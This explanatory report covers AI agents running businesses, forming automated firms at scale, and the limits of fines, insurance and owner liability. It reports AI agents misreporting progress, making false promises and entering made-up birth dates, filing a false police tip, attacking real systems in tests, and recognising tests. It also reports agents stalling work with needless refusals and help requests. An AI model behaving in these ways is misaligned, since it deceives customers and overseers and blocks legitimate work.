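One success out of two is encouraging, but the figures came from Skyfall, and the percentage is hard to interpret without the dollar amounts. Monthly revenue could have grown from $1,000 to $2,277 or from $100,000 to $227,700. The owner's part in the growth is also unclear. An owner who chooses the strategy and approves the big decisions may be doing the most important work, even if it takes only an hour a week.

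Companies that sell software for "zero-human companies" have an even stronger reason to publish impressive revenue. Their own revenue proves little, because it may come from subscriptions paid by hopeful founders whose businesses never earn anything. Outsiders could check such claims with a few records:

- statements from the payment processor, after refunds, showing how many separate customers paid;
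- all the costs, including advertising, computing and the price of buying the business;
- a log of every human decision and how long each took;
- the results of similar businesses that people ran over the same months.

The log of human decisions is probably the most important record for the argument about regulation, but companies seldom publish one. A business that makes $10,000 a month is easy to copy thousands of times if it takes two hours of human work, but not if it needs its founder's attention all day, however much of the routine work AI does.

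### Lack of ability or lack of access

The trials failed for two reasons. Sometimes the agent did the job badly, and sometimes it was competent but lacked the permission, identity or registration it needed. A better model might fix the first problem without affecting the second.

HurumoAI, a start-up staffed by AI agents, is an example of agents doing their jobs badly. The journalist Evan Ratliff founded it in 2025 and described it in *Wired* and on his podcast *Shell Game*. The agents reported user tests and other progress that had never happened. When he joked about a company trip, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning it and used up the credit he had bought to run them. They helped build a working prototype within about three months, but a human assistant had to write software to limit how much they talked in meetings.

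Steve-001 had a similar problem with loops a year later. During a website update, two agents kept assigning the work back to each other. This happened partly because one of them lacked permission to make the change, but neither took responsibility or asked someone who could. The system eventually changed its own rules and added an agent to settle such disputes. This is an improvement on HurumoAI, which needed a person to impose a limit, though Skyfall did not say how long the repair took.

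Invented facts also remain a problem. Gemini 4 Neon promised customers things it did not yet have. For a regulator, this is more serious than a loop, which mostly costs the owner money, because a false promise costs the customer money, and a heater sold with an invented safety certificate could start a fire.

Other failures came from lack of access. In March 2026, AccountingWEB, a news site for accountants, ran a trial of an accounting firm with no humans. The firm had no anti-money-laundering registration and no insurance. An agent with perfect knowledge of tax law would have had the same problem, because someone still has to register the practice and answer for it.

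Everyday paperwork also caused trouble in Andon's 15 businesses. Astra refused to agree to terms of service when a website required them from one of its businesses. It also asked people to step in 21 times, although the trial was meant to run without them. Some sign-up forms asked for a date of birth. Fable refused to enter a false one, calling it "a false statement about identity". Neon made up a date twice, and completed tasks that the other models had passed to a person.

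Neon was therefore the most independent of the three partly because it was willing to lie. Developers face an awkward choice between a more honest agent that needs more help from people and a less honest one that can run a firm with nobody involved and leave false details in the records investigators would later use. Some platforms also ban accounts run by AI, and an honest agent would obey those bans.

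A person can remove most of these obstacles in an afternoon by opening the accounts, accepting the terms and signing the forms. Lack of access therefore holds back firms with no human owner much more than firms with a passive one. For the same reason, many automated firms will probably have a real person's name on their paperwork, which would help an investigator if that person were more than a front.

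### What AI can run now

An AI agent can already run a small business if the product is simple, the customers are already there and a person deals with the exceptions. Office vending machines and some small software businesses fit this description. The human work may be light, but someone must be available to restock the machine, approve large payments and step in when a customer talks the agent into something foolish.

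An agent can also manage a shop or café with human staff, or start an online business and find a few customers within days, but so far agents have lost money doing both. A person must still hold any licence or professional registration the work requires, even if the agent does nearly everything else. The phone accessories shop from the earlier example is close to what present agents can manage. A human would need to set up the accounts, and the shop would probably make money only if it already had regular customers.

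Agents have improved quickly. In mid-2025, Claudius lost money selling snacks to Anthropic's own staff. By the end of 2026, agents were inventing businesses, building websites and selling to strangers. Their profits have grown more slowly than their skills, because a business can do most things well and still lose money on advertising. Andon thinks the leading models are getting close to running a profitable business on their own. Fable's advertising figures support this, as long as computing is cheap.

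At this pace, some kinds of online business will probably be profitable with very little human help well before 2030. This is much less certain for businesses with premises, staff or complicated products, because the only two trials lost money. Repeating the 15-business trial for six months, with human founders as competitors and computing costs included, would be far more informative than another simulation.

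Regulators can't wait until AI-run businesses are profitable before they act, though. The onion contract, the illegal wage offer and the false birth dates all came from agents whose businesses were small or losing money. A shop that loses $200 before it closes can still sell a dangerous heater, and an owner who expects one shop in a hundred to succeed may accept that kind of loss on the other 99.

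## Setting up automated firms in large numbers

American law lets one person own as many companies as they can pay for. Each new company needs a human for a few steps, mainly getting a tax number and opening a bank account, but the same person can usually do this for many companies. An owner who expects one company in a hundred to succeed could legally open a hundred. Finding customers for them would be much harder than registering them.

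### From filing to first sale

Suppose the owner of the phone accessories shop wants to open another online shop, this time as a Delaware LLC with an AI agent as its manager.

Someone first has to file a short certificate with the state. The filer must be a human or a company, because an AI agent is not a legal person. The agent can still fill in the form. The certificate doesn't have to name the owner, and LoPucki found nothing in Delaware's corporation law that requires the filer even to know who the owner is, so one filing company can file certificates for thousands of clients.

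Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, said in 2025 that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to GovTech's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. She is probably right about an agent acting alone, but the human's part can be limited to signing a form that the agent has completed. Even the proposed AIC would keep "a single human", according to a TechRadar headline.

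An LLC, unlike a corporation, can have another company as its manager. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* proposes allowing AI managers as well, but only in private firms that are not corporations, because corporations tend to affect more people. That reasoning is weaker if one owner can run 1,000 small LLCs, which together could also affect many people.

Delaware has not always checked that a corporation has a human director. LoPucki filed an online annual report for his own corporation without naming a human director. The state took his payment and still listed the corporation as in good standing in August 2017.

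The shop also needs a registered agent in Delaware to receive legal papers. An owner can do this for free, according to ZenBusiness' *Delaware LLC Cost*, but most corporations use a service company, which may act for thousands of them. The corporation must give its agent the name of a human contact, but LoPucki points out that this contact may be a hired stand-in who has never met the owner.

Getting a tax number is the first step that clearly requires a particular human. The IRS, the US tax agency, requires a business to name a "responsible party", who must be an individual. According to the National Law Review, this person must be a true owner or principal officer of the business. The IRS also gives each responsible party only one number a day. At that rate, getting numbers for 1,000 firms would take one person 1,000 days, or ten people 100 days.

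The daily limit slows owners down but does not cap how many tax numbers they can get in total. Applicants have used nine Social Security numbers to request more than 10,000 tax numbers for similar businesses, and the agency has issued thousands of numbers in violation of its daily limit.

Opening a bank account involves the most serious check. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, sets out a bank's duties when a company opens an account in *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*. The bank must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one individual who controls it, and verify their identities. It must also understand the customer's business and watch for suspicious payments. The same person can appear on 1,000 applications, but a bank that notices will probably ask why.

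Since February 2026, banks have not had to repeat the ownership check each time an existing customer opens another account, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN eases beneficial ownership reporting requirements* (2026). This hardly helps an owner of 1,000 new companies, because each company is a new customer.

The licences a firm needs depend on what it sells. A seller of phone cases may need little more than registration for sales tax, and one person can sign for many such firms. A pharmacy or an accounting practice needs a qualified human, who often has to supervise the work and so cannot serve 1,000 firms.

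Finally, the shop needs a payment processor to handle its card sales. Processors also ask for a human representative, and one person can represent several shops. Once the processor approves the account, the agent can make its first sale. Andon's 15 businesses started with bank accounts and a way to take payments, so the trial shows little about how long these steps would take an owner with 1,000 firms.

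### A company with no members

More radically, an LLC might continue with no owner at all. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) argued that American law already allows this. A founder forms an LLC whose operating agreement, the private contract that governs it, requires the company to do whatever a piece of software decides. The founder then withdraws, leaving the LLC without members, the legal term for its owners.

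The LLC keeps its legal personality, so in practice the software can act through it. LoPucki reports that Bayern also observed that the software could then form more companies and put other software in charge of them.

Critics think courts would not allow LLCs without members. Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argues that an LLC stops being an LLC once it has no members. New York's statute, for instance, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons" and uses human pronouns for managers.

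In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) replies that a definition cannot override a statute's operative provisions. New York's statute allows an LLC to continue for a time without members, and Virginia's allows one to form without any. The pronouns do not show that managers must be human, since companies have managed LLCs in New York for decades.

How long an LLC could last without members is less clear. Bayern (2019) discusses a common default rule that dissolves a memberless LLC after 90 days, and a 180-day rule in New York. He thinks a founder can write an operating agreement that avoids these limits. A court might find that legislators meant only to cover a temporary gap, such as the death of a sole owner.

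Bayern's practical argument is stronger. Even if the law requires an LLC to have members, they can be powerless. He imagines an LLC with 1,000 scattered members, 990 of whom must agree before anything changes. Two LLCs could also own each other. Only one state would have to accept such an arrangement, because other states normally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of its home state. The operating agreement is private, so outsiders might never learn of it. Bayern said in Cambridge Blog's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021) that these ideas "already work today" and would be very hard to prevent.

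A memberless LLC would still have trouble opening a bank account, because the bank must identify an individual in control. If the founder opened the account before withdrawing, the bank would have the founder's name and investigators could start there. Bayern acknowledges that the software would also have to hire a lawyer whenever someone sued the company, or lose by default. And a founder who withdraws gives up any right to the profits, so most people who want 1,000 shops have little reason to withdraw.

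LoPucki accepts Bayern's reading of the law and finds it alarming. He expects companies with no human controller to do best in crime, because nobody can imprison software, and a company gives it a legal identity behind which to trade. He thinks preventing this would take four changes:

- direct regulation of how developers program advanced AI;
- a ban on algorithms controlling companies;
- disclosure of the humans behind every company;
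- automatic tracing of money across borders in real time.

LoPucki doubted that governments would make these changes in time. His warning applies to few businesses so far, since most people who set up a criminal firm want its money, which gives investigators someone to trace. Some current models would also refuse part of the work, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when a form asked for a date of birth, but a criminal could choose a model less likely to refuse.

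### Who has to name the owner

Ownership disclosure is the most direct way to find the person behind 1,000 companies. It requires each company to name its beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control it, even if they do so through other companies.

The US Congress passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, on 1 January 2021. LoPucki had not expected it to pass, and in 2018 he cited an estimate that an earlier version of the bill had a 1% chance. The law has since lost nearly all its effect.

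Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues report in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* that the beneficial ownership reporting rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies. After a series of court challenges, the Treasury stopped enforcing it against American companies in March 2025. An interim rule later that month left only about 20,000 companies covered, all formed abroad.

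The exemption became permanent in August 2026. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced that the government would also delete the information Americans had already reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the requirement a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners and said ending it would not compromise national security.

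Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* cautions that the law may apply to American companies again. Congress has not repealed the Act, so a later administration could probably restore reporting with a new rule, but it would have to collect most of the information again.

New York tried to fill the gap. Its LLC Transparency Act is the only state law modelled on the federal one, according to Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?*, but it used the federal definitions, so it narrowed when the federal rule did. The legislature passed a bill to separate the two laws. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2025, so only LLCs formed abroad have to report, according to Morgan Lewis' *Governor’s Veto Limits NY LLC Transparency Act to Non-US LLCs* (2026). Reinvent Albany's *Confirmation Hochul Veto Has Wrecked Key NYS Anti-Money-Laundering Law* (2026)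 puts these at 0.04% of LLCs in the United States. The District of Columbia does require companies to name owners with stakes of 10% or more.

An investigator can still ask a bank or the IRS about one American company. Finding out which other companies the same person owns is much harder, because the information is scattered among many banks and states. The federal database could have helped investigators find those companies.

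Britain makes this easier by requiring companies to name the people with significant control over them, usually those with more than 25% of the shares or votes, on a register that anyone can search for free. Since November 2025, new directors and owners with significant control have also had to verify their identity. EU countries keep ownership registers too, but the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 against opening them to the whole public. Authorities and people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering, can still use them.

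An identity check proves that the named person exists, but not that they make the decisions. LoPucki therefore thinks governments would also have to judge whether each named owner is plausible. Disclosure would still help against a human front. Investigators told the World Bank that fronts usually confess when the police arrive.

Enforcement matters as much as the rule. LoPucki describes a study in which J.C. Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. International standards required these firms to identify their customers, yet almost half did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. In an earlier test, Sharman formed a Nevada company whose papers did not mention him and opened an account for it at one of the five largest American banks, using a scan of a driving licence with an old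 address. American banks have since had to check who owns a company, so that test might fail today.

### Trading without a bank account

An owner could avoid the bank's checks by trading in digital money. Bayern's 2014 essay started from the idea that Bitcoin lets software do business without a bank or a financial identity tied to a human. But Bitcoin's price changes too much for most ordinary trade. Stablecoins are digital tokens whose issuers aim to keep them worth a fixed amount, usually one dollar, and a program can hold them in a digital wallet that has no name attached.

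Companies have also begun to build payment systems for AI agents. In x402, which the crypto company Coinbase launched in 2025, a website quotes a price to an agent and the agent pays in stablecoins without opening an account. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, attaches a record to a purchase showing that the user permitted it, and also works with bank cards. A regulator would find an agent's owner more easily through Google's system than through an anonymous wallet.

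In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to reduce transaction costs, the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing terms and making sure the other side keeps to them. Direct payments would suit a firm that sells other agents small digital services, such as data or computing time.

Stablecoins suit the phone accessories shop poorly, because most of its customers pay by card and its suppliers and advertising platforms expect ordinary money. To turn stablecoins into dollars, the shop would normally need an exchange that checks identities, and the issuers of some stablecoins can freeze them. The companies in Critch's version 1a could stop using banks only because their trading partners did too.

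Total stablecoin transfers are a poor measure of how common automated firms have become. They include exchanges moving coins between their own wallets and traders buying other digital currencies, neither of which involves an automated firm selling anything.

### What 1,000 firms would cost

Forming an LLC in Delaware costs $110, and the annual tax is $300, according to Zenind's *Delaware C-Corp and LLC Fees in 2026*. The table adds an assumed $50 a year for a registered agent. The cost of running the AI depends on the model and how heavily it is used, so the table uses three assumed amounts per firm.

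| First-year cost of 1,000 firms | AI at $1 a day | AI at $10 a day | AI at $100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing fees | $110,000 | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| Annual tax | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Registered agents | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| AI models | $365,000 | $3,650,000 | $36,500,000 |
| Total | $825,000 | $4,110,000 | $36,960,000 |

After the first year, each company costs $350 a year to keep, or just under a dollar a day, so an agent that costs more than that is the larger expense. If the agent costs $10 a day, each shop would have to earn about $4,000 a year after paying for its goods and advertising, to cover the agent and the company.

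The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Division of Corporations Fee Schedule* (2026) lists one-hour processing at $1,000 a document. Using it for 1,000 firms would add $1 million, which an owner who can wait has no reason to pay.

A single LLC could run all 1,000 shops for $110 and then $300 a year. Separate companies cost $300 a year each, but they stop a fire caused by one shop's heaters from bankrupting the other 999. That fee is small for a profitable shop but large for one that sells almost nothing.

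The fees therefore discourage speculative firms more than successful ones. But the company, not its owner, owes the annual tax, and the penalty for missing it is $200 plus interest, according to Zenind. An owner could abandon the failed firms and leave Delaware to collect from companies with no money.

### Copying a good manager

Byrnes's entrepreneur relies on copying AI founders. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI managers could be copied too, and that each copy would know everything the original had learned. The owner of 1,000 shops would therefore need to work out only once how to run a profitable shop.

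One of Patel's readers objected that computing power would limit the number of copies, because existing American data centres could run perhaps tens of millions of AI workers. Even if that estimate is right, that would be more than enough to staff 100,000 small firms. Another reader worried that every copy would make the same mistakes. If the original manager buys chargers that overheat, the other 999 may buy them too.

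Shared mistakes would multiply the harm, but they could also help a regulator. A test that exposes a fault in one manager would probably expose it in all the others, and identical behaviour might reveal that supposedly unrelated shops have the same owner.

Copies also make it harder to tell who acted. *How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each AI action to a human, so that courts can hold the human responsible. "Thick" identity distinguishes one AI agent from another, which matters when no human fully controls them. Registering 1,000 LLCs establishes neither, because one agent could run them all and a single LLC could contain 1,000 agents. The article proposes an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI runs.

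### What copying cannot provide

Automated firms would mainly be short of customers. At the rate Claude Fable 5.2's businesses spent money in Andon's trial, 1,000 such businesses would spend about $342,000 in just over three days, more than their state tax for the year. They would also compete with one another. If 1,000 shops bid for the same search advert, its price would rise, and most of the extra money would go to the advertising platform.

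Shahidi and colleagues describe a similar effect in hiring. AI has made job applications so easy to write that many employers now receive several times as many as before. Each applicant has good reason to use AI, but together they make the process worse for everyone. Online shops that are easy to set up could overwhelm shoppers in the same way and push them towards names they already know.

A new shop has no trusted brand. An owner could give all 1,000 shops the same trusted brand, but a regulator could then link them easily, and a scandal at one would hurt the rest. Separate names make the shops harder to link, but each shop then has to earn its own reviews.

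Capital and physical goods set further limits. Stocking 1,000 shops with $1,000 of goods each costs $1 million, and lenders will hesitate to fund companies with no trading history. Someone also has to store the goods, ship them and take back the faulty ones. One warehouse could serve all the shops, but an inspector could then find every shop's chargers at a single address.

Automated firms also take up human time. If each firm needs two hours of a person's attention a month, 1,000 firms need 2,000 hours a month, the work of about 12 full-time employees. Firms that require a licensed professional would need much more. Large numbers of automated firms will therefore probably appear first in online services, where an owner needs little stock and often no licence.

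## Why penalties may fail to deter an automated firm

An online business with little stock and no premises may be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay a penalty. A regulator could find such a business and win the case without deterring the next one. The economic theory of deterrence helps explain when fines fail and which remedies might work instead.

### When a fine deters

The modern theory of deterrence comes largely from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in the 1960s that economists could explain crime with their usual analysis of choice, without a special theory of the criminal mind. On this view, people offend when they expect to gain more than they lose. The expected loss is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. This suggests that a government can deter more offenders cheaply by raising fines, which costs it almost nothing, instead of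 hiring more investigators, who must be paid every year.

Raising a fine beyond what the offender owns does not deter them further. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000. That person will treat the liability as if it were $30,000, because a court cannot collect more.

Put together, the two ideas give a simple test. Let g be what a firm gains by breaking a rule, p the chance that it has to pay a fine, F the fine and A the firm's assets. The fine deters the firm only if

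p × min(F, A) ≥ g

where min(F, A) is the smaller of the two amounts.

Suppose the phone accessories shop can save $40,000 by skipping legally required safety tests on its chargers. Suppose also that the fine is $500,000 and that regulators catch one offender in ten.

| Fine | Shop's assets | Expected penalty | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $500,000 or more | $50,000 | Yes |
| $500,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 | No |
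| $5 million | $50,000 | $5,000 | No |
| $500,000 | $400,000 | $40,000 | Just |

With assets of $50,000, the shop gains by skipping the tests, however large the fine. Regulators would have to catch eight in ten offenders to change that. In the table, the shop has already paid the $40,000 to its owner. If the money were still in the shop's account, a court could take it too, but the expected penalty would rise only to $9,000.

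Shavell finds that people with too few assets to pay for all the harm they might cause start risky businesses they would otherwise avoid, and take too little care in running them. The second problem is smaller when the law holds a firm liable only for carelessness. Suppose a shop with $100,000 in assets can buy a $1,500 inspection that would cut the chance of a $1 million fire from 2% to 1%. If the shop is liable for any fire it causes, the inspection reduces its expected liability by only $1,000, so it doesn't inspect. If it is liable only when careless, inspecting removes its whole expected liability of $2,000, so it pays for the inspection.

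Strict product liability makes it easier for an injured customer to win her case, but it may give a firm with few assets less reason to be careful than a negligence rule would. A negligence rule, however, works only if a court can tell whether the firm took care, which may be difficult when an AI agent made the decision.

Some AI businesses already have too little money to pay for the harm they could cause. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes start-ups that sell AI legal help as "a classic judgment-proof problem", because many have limited funds and could make mistakes that cost clients far more than the companies own.

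### Cases that outlast the firm

A firm can also escape a fine by closing before the case ends. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue that economists should distinguish between defendants who escape and defendants who cannot pay. A larger fine can make up for a low chance of catching a rich offender, but it has no effect on an offender who would already lose everything if caught.

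Suppose automated firms last six months on average, with the same chance of closing each month regardless of age, and a case takes 18 months. About 5% of offenders (e^(−18/6)) would still exist when the case ends. Even a shop with $500,000 in assets would face an expected fine of $2,500 (10% × 5% × $500,000). To restore deterrence, both the fine and the shop's assets would have to be about $8 million.

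Real cases often take much longer than 18 months. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, closed 36 enforcement operations in the year to March 2026. Seven of them took less than two years and 15 took more than five, according to the FCA's *Enforcement data*. The law firm Ashurst found that 101 FCA investigations that closed between November 2024 and July 2025 took an average of 62 months. Investigations that closed in 2023/24 averaged 42 months, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA enforcement an end of term report*.

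These averages include many old cases, and financial investigations are usually more complicated than a case about untested chargers. The FCA is also getting faster. Between July 2024 and March 2026, ten of its operations reached a public outcome within 16 months.

Ordinary firms, however, last much longer than six months. In the United States, 79.6% of new businesses survive their first year and 50.6% survive five years (Van Dyke, 2025, *Small Business Failure Rates in 2024*). The lowest first-year survival rate for any region since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began publishing these figures in 1994 is 71.4%. If firms lasted six months on average, only about 14% would survive a year. In the UK, 9.8% of businesses closed in 2024, according to the Office for National Statistics. The table compares firms that close at that rate with firms that last six months on average.

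| Length of the case | Still open, if firms last six months on average | Still open, at the UK closure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 61% | 97% |
| 18 months | 5% | 86% |
| 42 months | 0.1% | 70% |
| 62 months | 0.003% | 59% |

New firms close sooner than established ones, so the last column is slightly too optimistic for them. Even so, most ordinary firms still exist when a regulator finishes a case, so slow enforcement does limited damage today. It would do much more if owners treated companies as disposable. Nobody yet knows how long automated firms will last, but low set-up costs make it easier to abandon one and start another.

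Courts in many countries can revive a dissolved company so that someone can sue it, but that does not bring back its money. Regulators therefore need to act early. They can ask a court to freeze a suspect's assets while the case continues, and the FCA obtained eight new freezing orders in 2025/26. The FCA can also restrict a firm it has authorised without waiting for a full investigation, as it did when it stopped BeAccount, an electronic money company, from providing payment services and required it to return customers' funds. But the FCA had this power because BeAccount needed its authorisation to operate, which an online shop selling phone accessories usually does not.

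### More offenders than investigators

If 200 new offenders appear each month and a regulator closes 50 cases, the backlog grows by 150 cases a month, or 1,800 a year. Fifty a month is more than some large regulators manage. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, filed 456 enforcement actions in the 2025 financial year, or 38 a month, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026). It closed another 1,095 matters without taking action. The FCA opened 33 enforcement operations in its most recent year.

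A backlog also weakens deterrence by lowering each firm's chance of paying a fine. If the shop can pay the $500,000, deterrence requires a chance of at least 8%. A regulator that wins 50 cases a month can maintain that chance for up to 625 new offenders a month. At 1,000 a month, the chance falls to 5% and the expected fine to $25,000, so skipping the tests becomes profitable. More shops then skip them, which lowers the chance further. Deterrence could therefore seem to work well for years and then fail quickly.

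The calculation changes if many firms have the same owner. If four people owned all 200 of the month's offenders, four successful cases could deal with them. Investigators would first have to show which firms shared an owner, which is difficult in the United States without a register of owners.

Regulators can also handle many cases when the rule is simple. The FCA cancelled the authorisation of 1,264 firms in 2025/26, many of them for failures such as not paying a fee or not filing a return. A computer can detect these failures, and nobody has to investigate motives. The FCA (2026) also reports that AI has cut the time needed to handle simpler cases from up to four hours to about six minutes. A requirement to upload a charger's test certificate would be much easier to enforce this way than a general duty to sell safe goods, though officials would still have to check that the certificates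 were real.

### What changes when AI runs the firm

All of these problems can arise with human managers too. For example, fraudsters used disposable companies long before AI agents existed. Replacing the managers with AI changes which penalties deter the firm and how investigators learn what it did.

Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people whose assets are too small for fines to deter them, because such people may still fear prison. That threat does not work on an AI agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) concludes that the usual ways of controlling someone who acts for you, including incentives, monitoring and enforcement, have no simple equivalents for AI agents.

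Not every agent is harder to deter than a human. An agent that pursues only profit might compare the expected fine with the gain more accurately than a manager who thinks he will never be caught. That accuracy would strengthen deterrence when the firm is rich and likely to be fined, but weaken it when the firm has only $50,000 to lose. Other agents refuse to do some illegal things regardless of the odds of being caught, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when a form asked for a date of birth. The effect of penalties therefore depends a lot on which model the owner chooses.

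#### Fewer insiders

The FCA received 1,369 disclosures from whistleblowers in 2025/26, 20% more than the year before, and more than 40% led directly to action. A firm with no employees would have no internal whistleblowers, though its customers and suppliers can still complain.

Losing insiders could be enough to make a fine ineffective. If that loss reduced the shop's chance of paying the fine from 10% to 7%, the expected fine would fall from $50,000 to $35,000, which is less than the shop saves by skipping the tests.

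AI agents might report offences themselves. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* describes research by Anthropic in which its models tried to contact the police when asked to do something that might be illegal. O'Reilly had seen this only in research. An owner could choose a model that does not report offences, or give the agent no way to contact anyone outside the firm. An agent's reports may also be wrong, so the police would have to check them.

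#### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, an AI agent sent the Philadelphia police false information about an unsolved killing. Anthropic had told the agent, its model Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One was a police page asking for information about the killing, and the model filled in the form, writing that it had seen someone "matching the description" in the area. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page did not describe a suspect, and the model left the optional name and contact fields blank. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal data, but not from submitting forms.

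Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them, although it was in their website's records, marked as spam.

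The police therefore had the message but did not know who had sent it. Anthropic had a full transcript of what the model did but took ten weeks to find the relevant part. Once Anthropic looked, the transcript left little doubt about what had happened, whereas a human who sent an anonymous tip might never have been identified. Detailed logs make an offence much easier to prove, but they help detect it only if someone searches them.

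Searching for incidents can be a large job. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find four incidents in which its models had attacked real systems or uploaded malicious software during security tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It began the review on 23 July and stopped all such tests that day, though the earliest incident it had found by then dated from April. It later found one from January, which it disclosed in September, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

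In these cases, a developer checked its own tests and chose to publish the results. An owner who profits from an agent's offence has no similar reason to search the logs, and may have good reason to delete them. Logs would raise the chance of a penalty much more if the law required firms to keep them and let regulators search them with software.

### Minimum capital

A minimum capital requirement of $400,000 would restore deterrence in the shop's case, because a 10% chance of losing that amount is an expected loss of $40,000, which equals the gain. In general, the required capital is the gain divided by the probability of being caught (g/p), so it doubles if regulators catch half as many offenders. Lawmakers could apply the requirement only to some kinds of firm, as Delaware's draft bill does for AICs.

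The requirement would also make it much more expensive to run automated firms in large numbers. An owner of 1,000 shops would have to set aside $400 million. If that money could otherwise earn 5% a year, each shop would cost the owner an extra $20,000 a year, several times the cost of an agent at $10 a day.

However, honest businesses would also have to hold the required assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that the best requirement is lower than the full harm a business might cause, because a higher one keeps out people whose business would do more good than harm. His earlier article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only $100,000. A $2 million requirement would exclude an owner who could easily pay the $100,000.

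Capital is also of little use if the owner can withdraw it before the case ends. A deposit with the state or a bank would solve this problem if it stayed in place for several years after the firm closed. That would be a heavy burden for a firm that expected to last six months, but such firms are the most likely to disappear.

### Compulsory insurance

A small firm needs much less money to buy insurance than to post a large deposit, because it pays only a premium each year. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person's expected liability is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, so the person has to weigh much more of the expected harm before starting the business.

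Insurance can also encourage care if the insurer can see what precautions a customer takes. Reducing the risk of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point then saves the customer $500 in premiums, while the same reduction saves someone without insurance $100 in expected liability. When the insurer can't see the precautions, insurance weakens the incentive to take care, because careful and careless customers pay the same premium and the insurer pays for the accident.

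AI might make a firm's precautions easier for an insurer to see. An insurer could give the shop's agent thousands of test purchases before setting a price, and read its logs afterwards, which it could not do with a human manager. The tests would be less useful if the agent recognised them, as Fable 5.2 did in a simulated vending business. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance could encourage carelessness unless liability also depends on whether the firm made checks, such as verifying the limits on its agent.

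The law would have to make insurance compulsory, because firms with few assets have little reason to buy it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that such firms would be paying to cover losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. It cites strong evidence from environmental law that firms take less care when they cannot pay for the damage, and that compulsory insurance can improve the results.

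Automated firms may struggle to find an insurer. By mid-2026, insurers had 2,369 filings in force across 49 US states that excluded generative AI from cover, according to RSE Magazine (2026). Insurers may be especially reluctant to cover copies of the same agent, because 1,000 shops using it could make the same mistake at once and all claim together. But *Acting with AI* reports that insurers, including Munich Re and its American subsidiary HSB, have begun to sell products specifically for AI liability. If lawmakers required cover before enough insurers offered it, the requirement would in effect ban many automated firms.

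Insurance suits accidents, such as a heater fire, better than deliberate offences. Insurers commonly refuse to pay for harm that a customer caused on purpose, and courts may refuse to enforce cover for conduct that is against public policy. If an agent decided to skip the safety tests without its owner's knowledge, the insurer and the owner would probably disagree about whether anyone had skipped them on purpose.

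### Making the owner pay

The most direct remedy is to make the owner liable for the firm's fines. If the owner of the phone accessories shop has $5 million, the expected fine returns to $50,000, even though the shop itself has only $50,000. The owner will also usually still exist when the case ends, and one investigation can cover all the owner's firms.

Shavell thinks holding an owner liable works to the extent that the owner has assets at stake and can control the risk. Even a passive owner can usually choose the agent's model, write its instructions and switch it off. Rhee (2026) argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* that potential liability to outsiders would give owners a reason to monitor their AI managers closely. A small investor with 1% of the shares has much less control, so a rule limited to controlling owners would be fairer and would discourage fewer people from investing.

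Even a fairly rich owner may be unable to pay the fines of many firms. Suppose someone owns 100 shops that each gain $40,000 by skipping the tests, or $4 million in total. If each shop has a 10% chance of being fined, the owner can expect about ten fines, totaling $5 million. But if the owner has moved the gains abroad and courts can reach only $1 million of their other assets, they will still be at least $3 million ahead. Courts would need to trace the gains as well as identify the owner.

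### AI designed to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. The legal researcher Hernandez Delgado (2025) explains in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that obeying the law would take priority over an agent's other goals. The agent would have legal duties without becoming a legal person, and Hernandez Delgado finds a similar arrangement in Spanish law.

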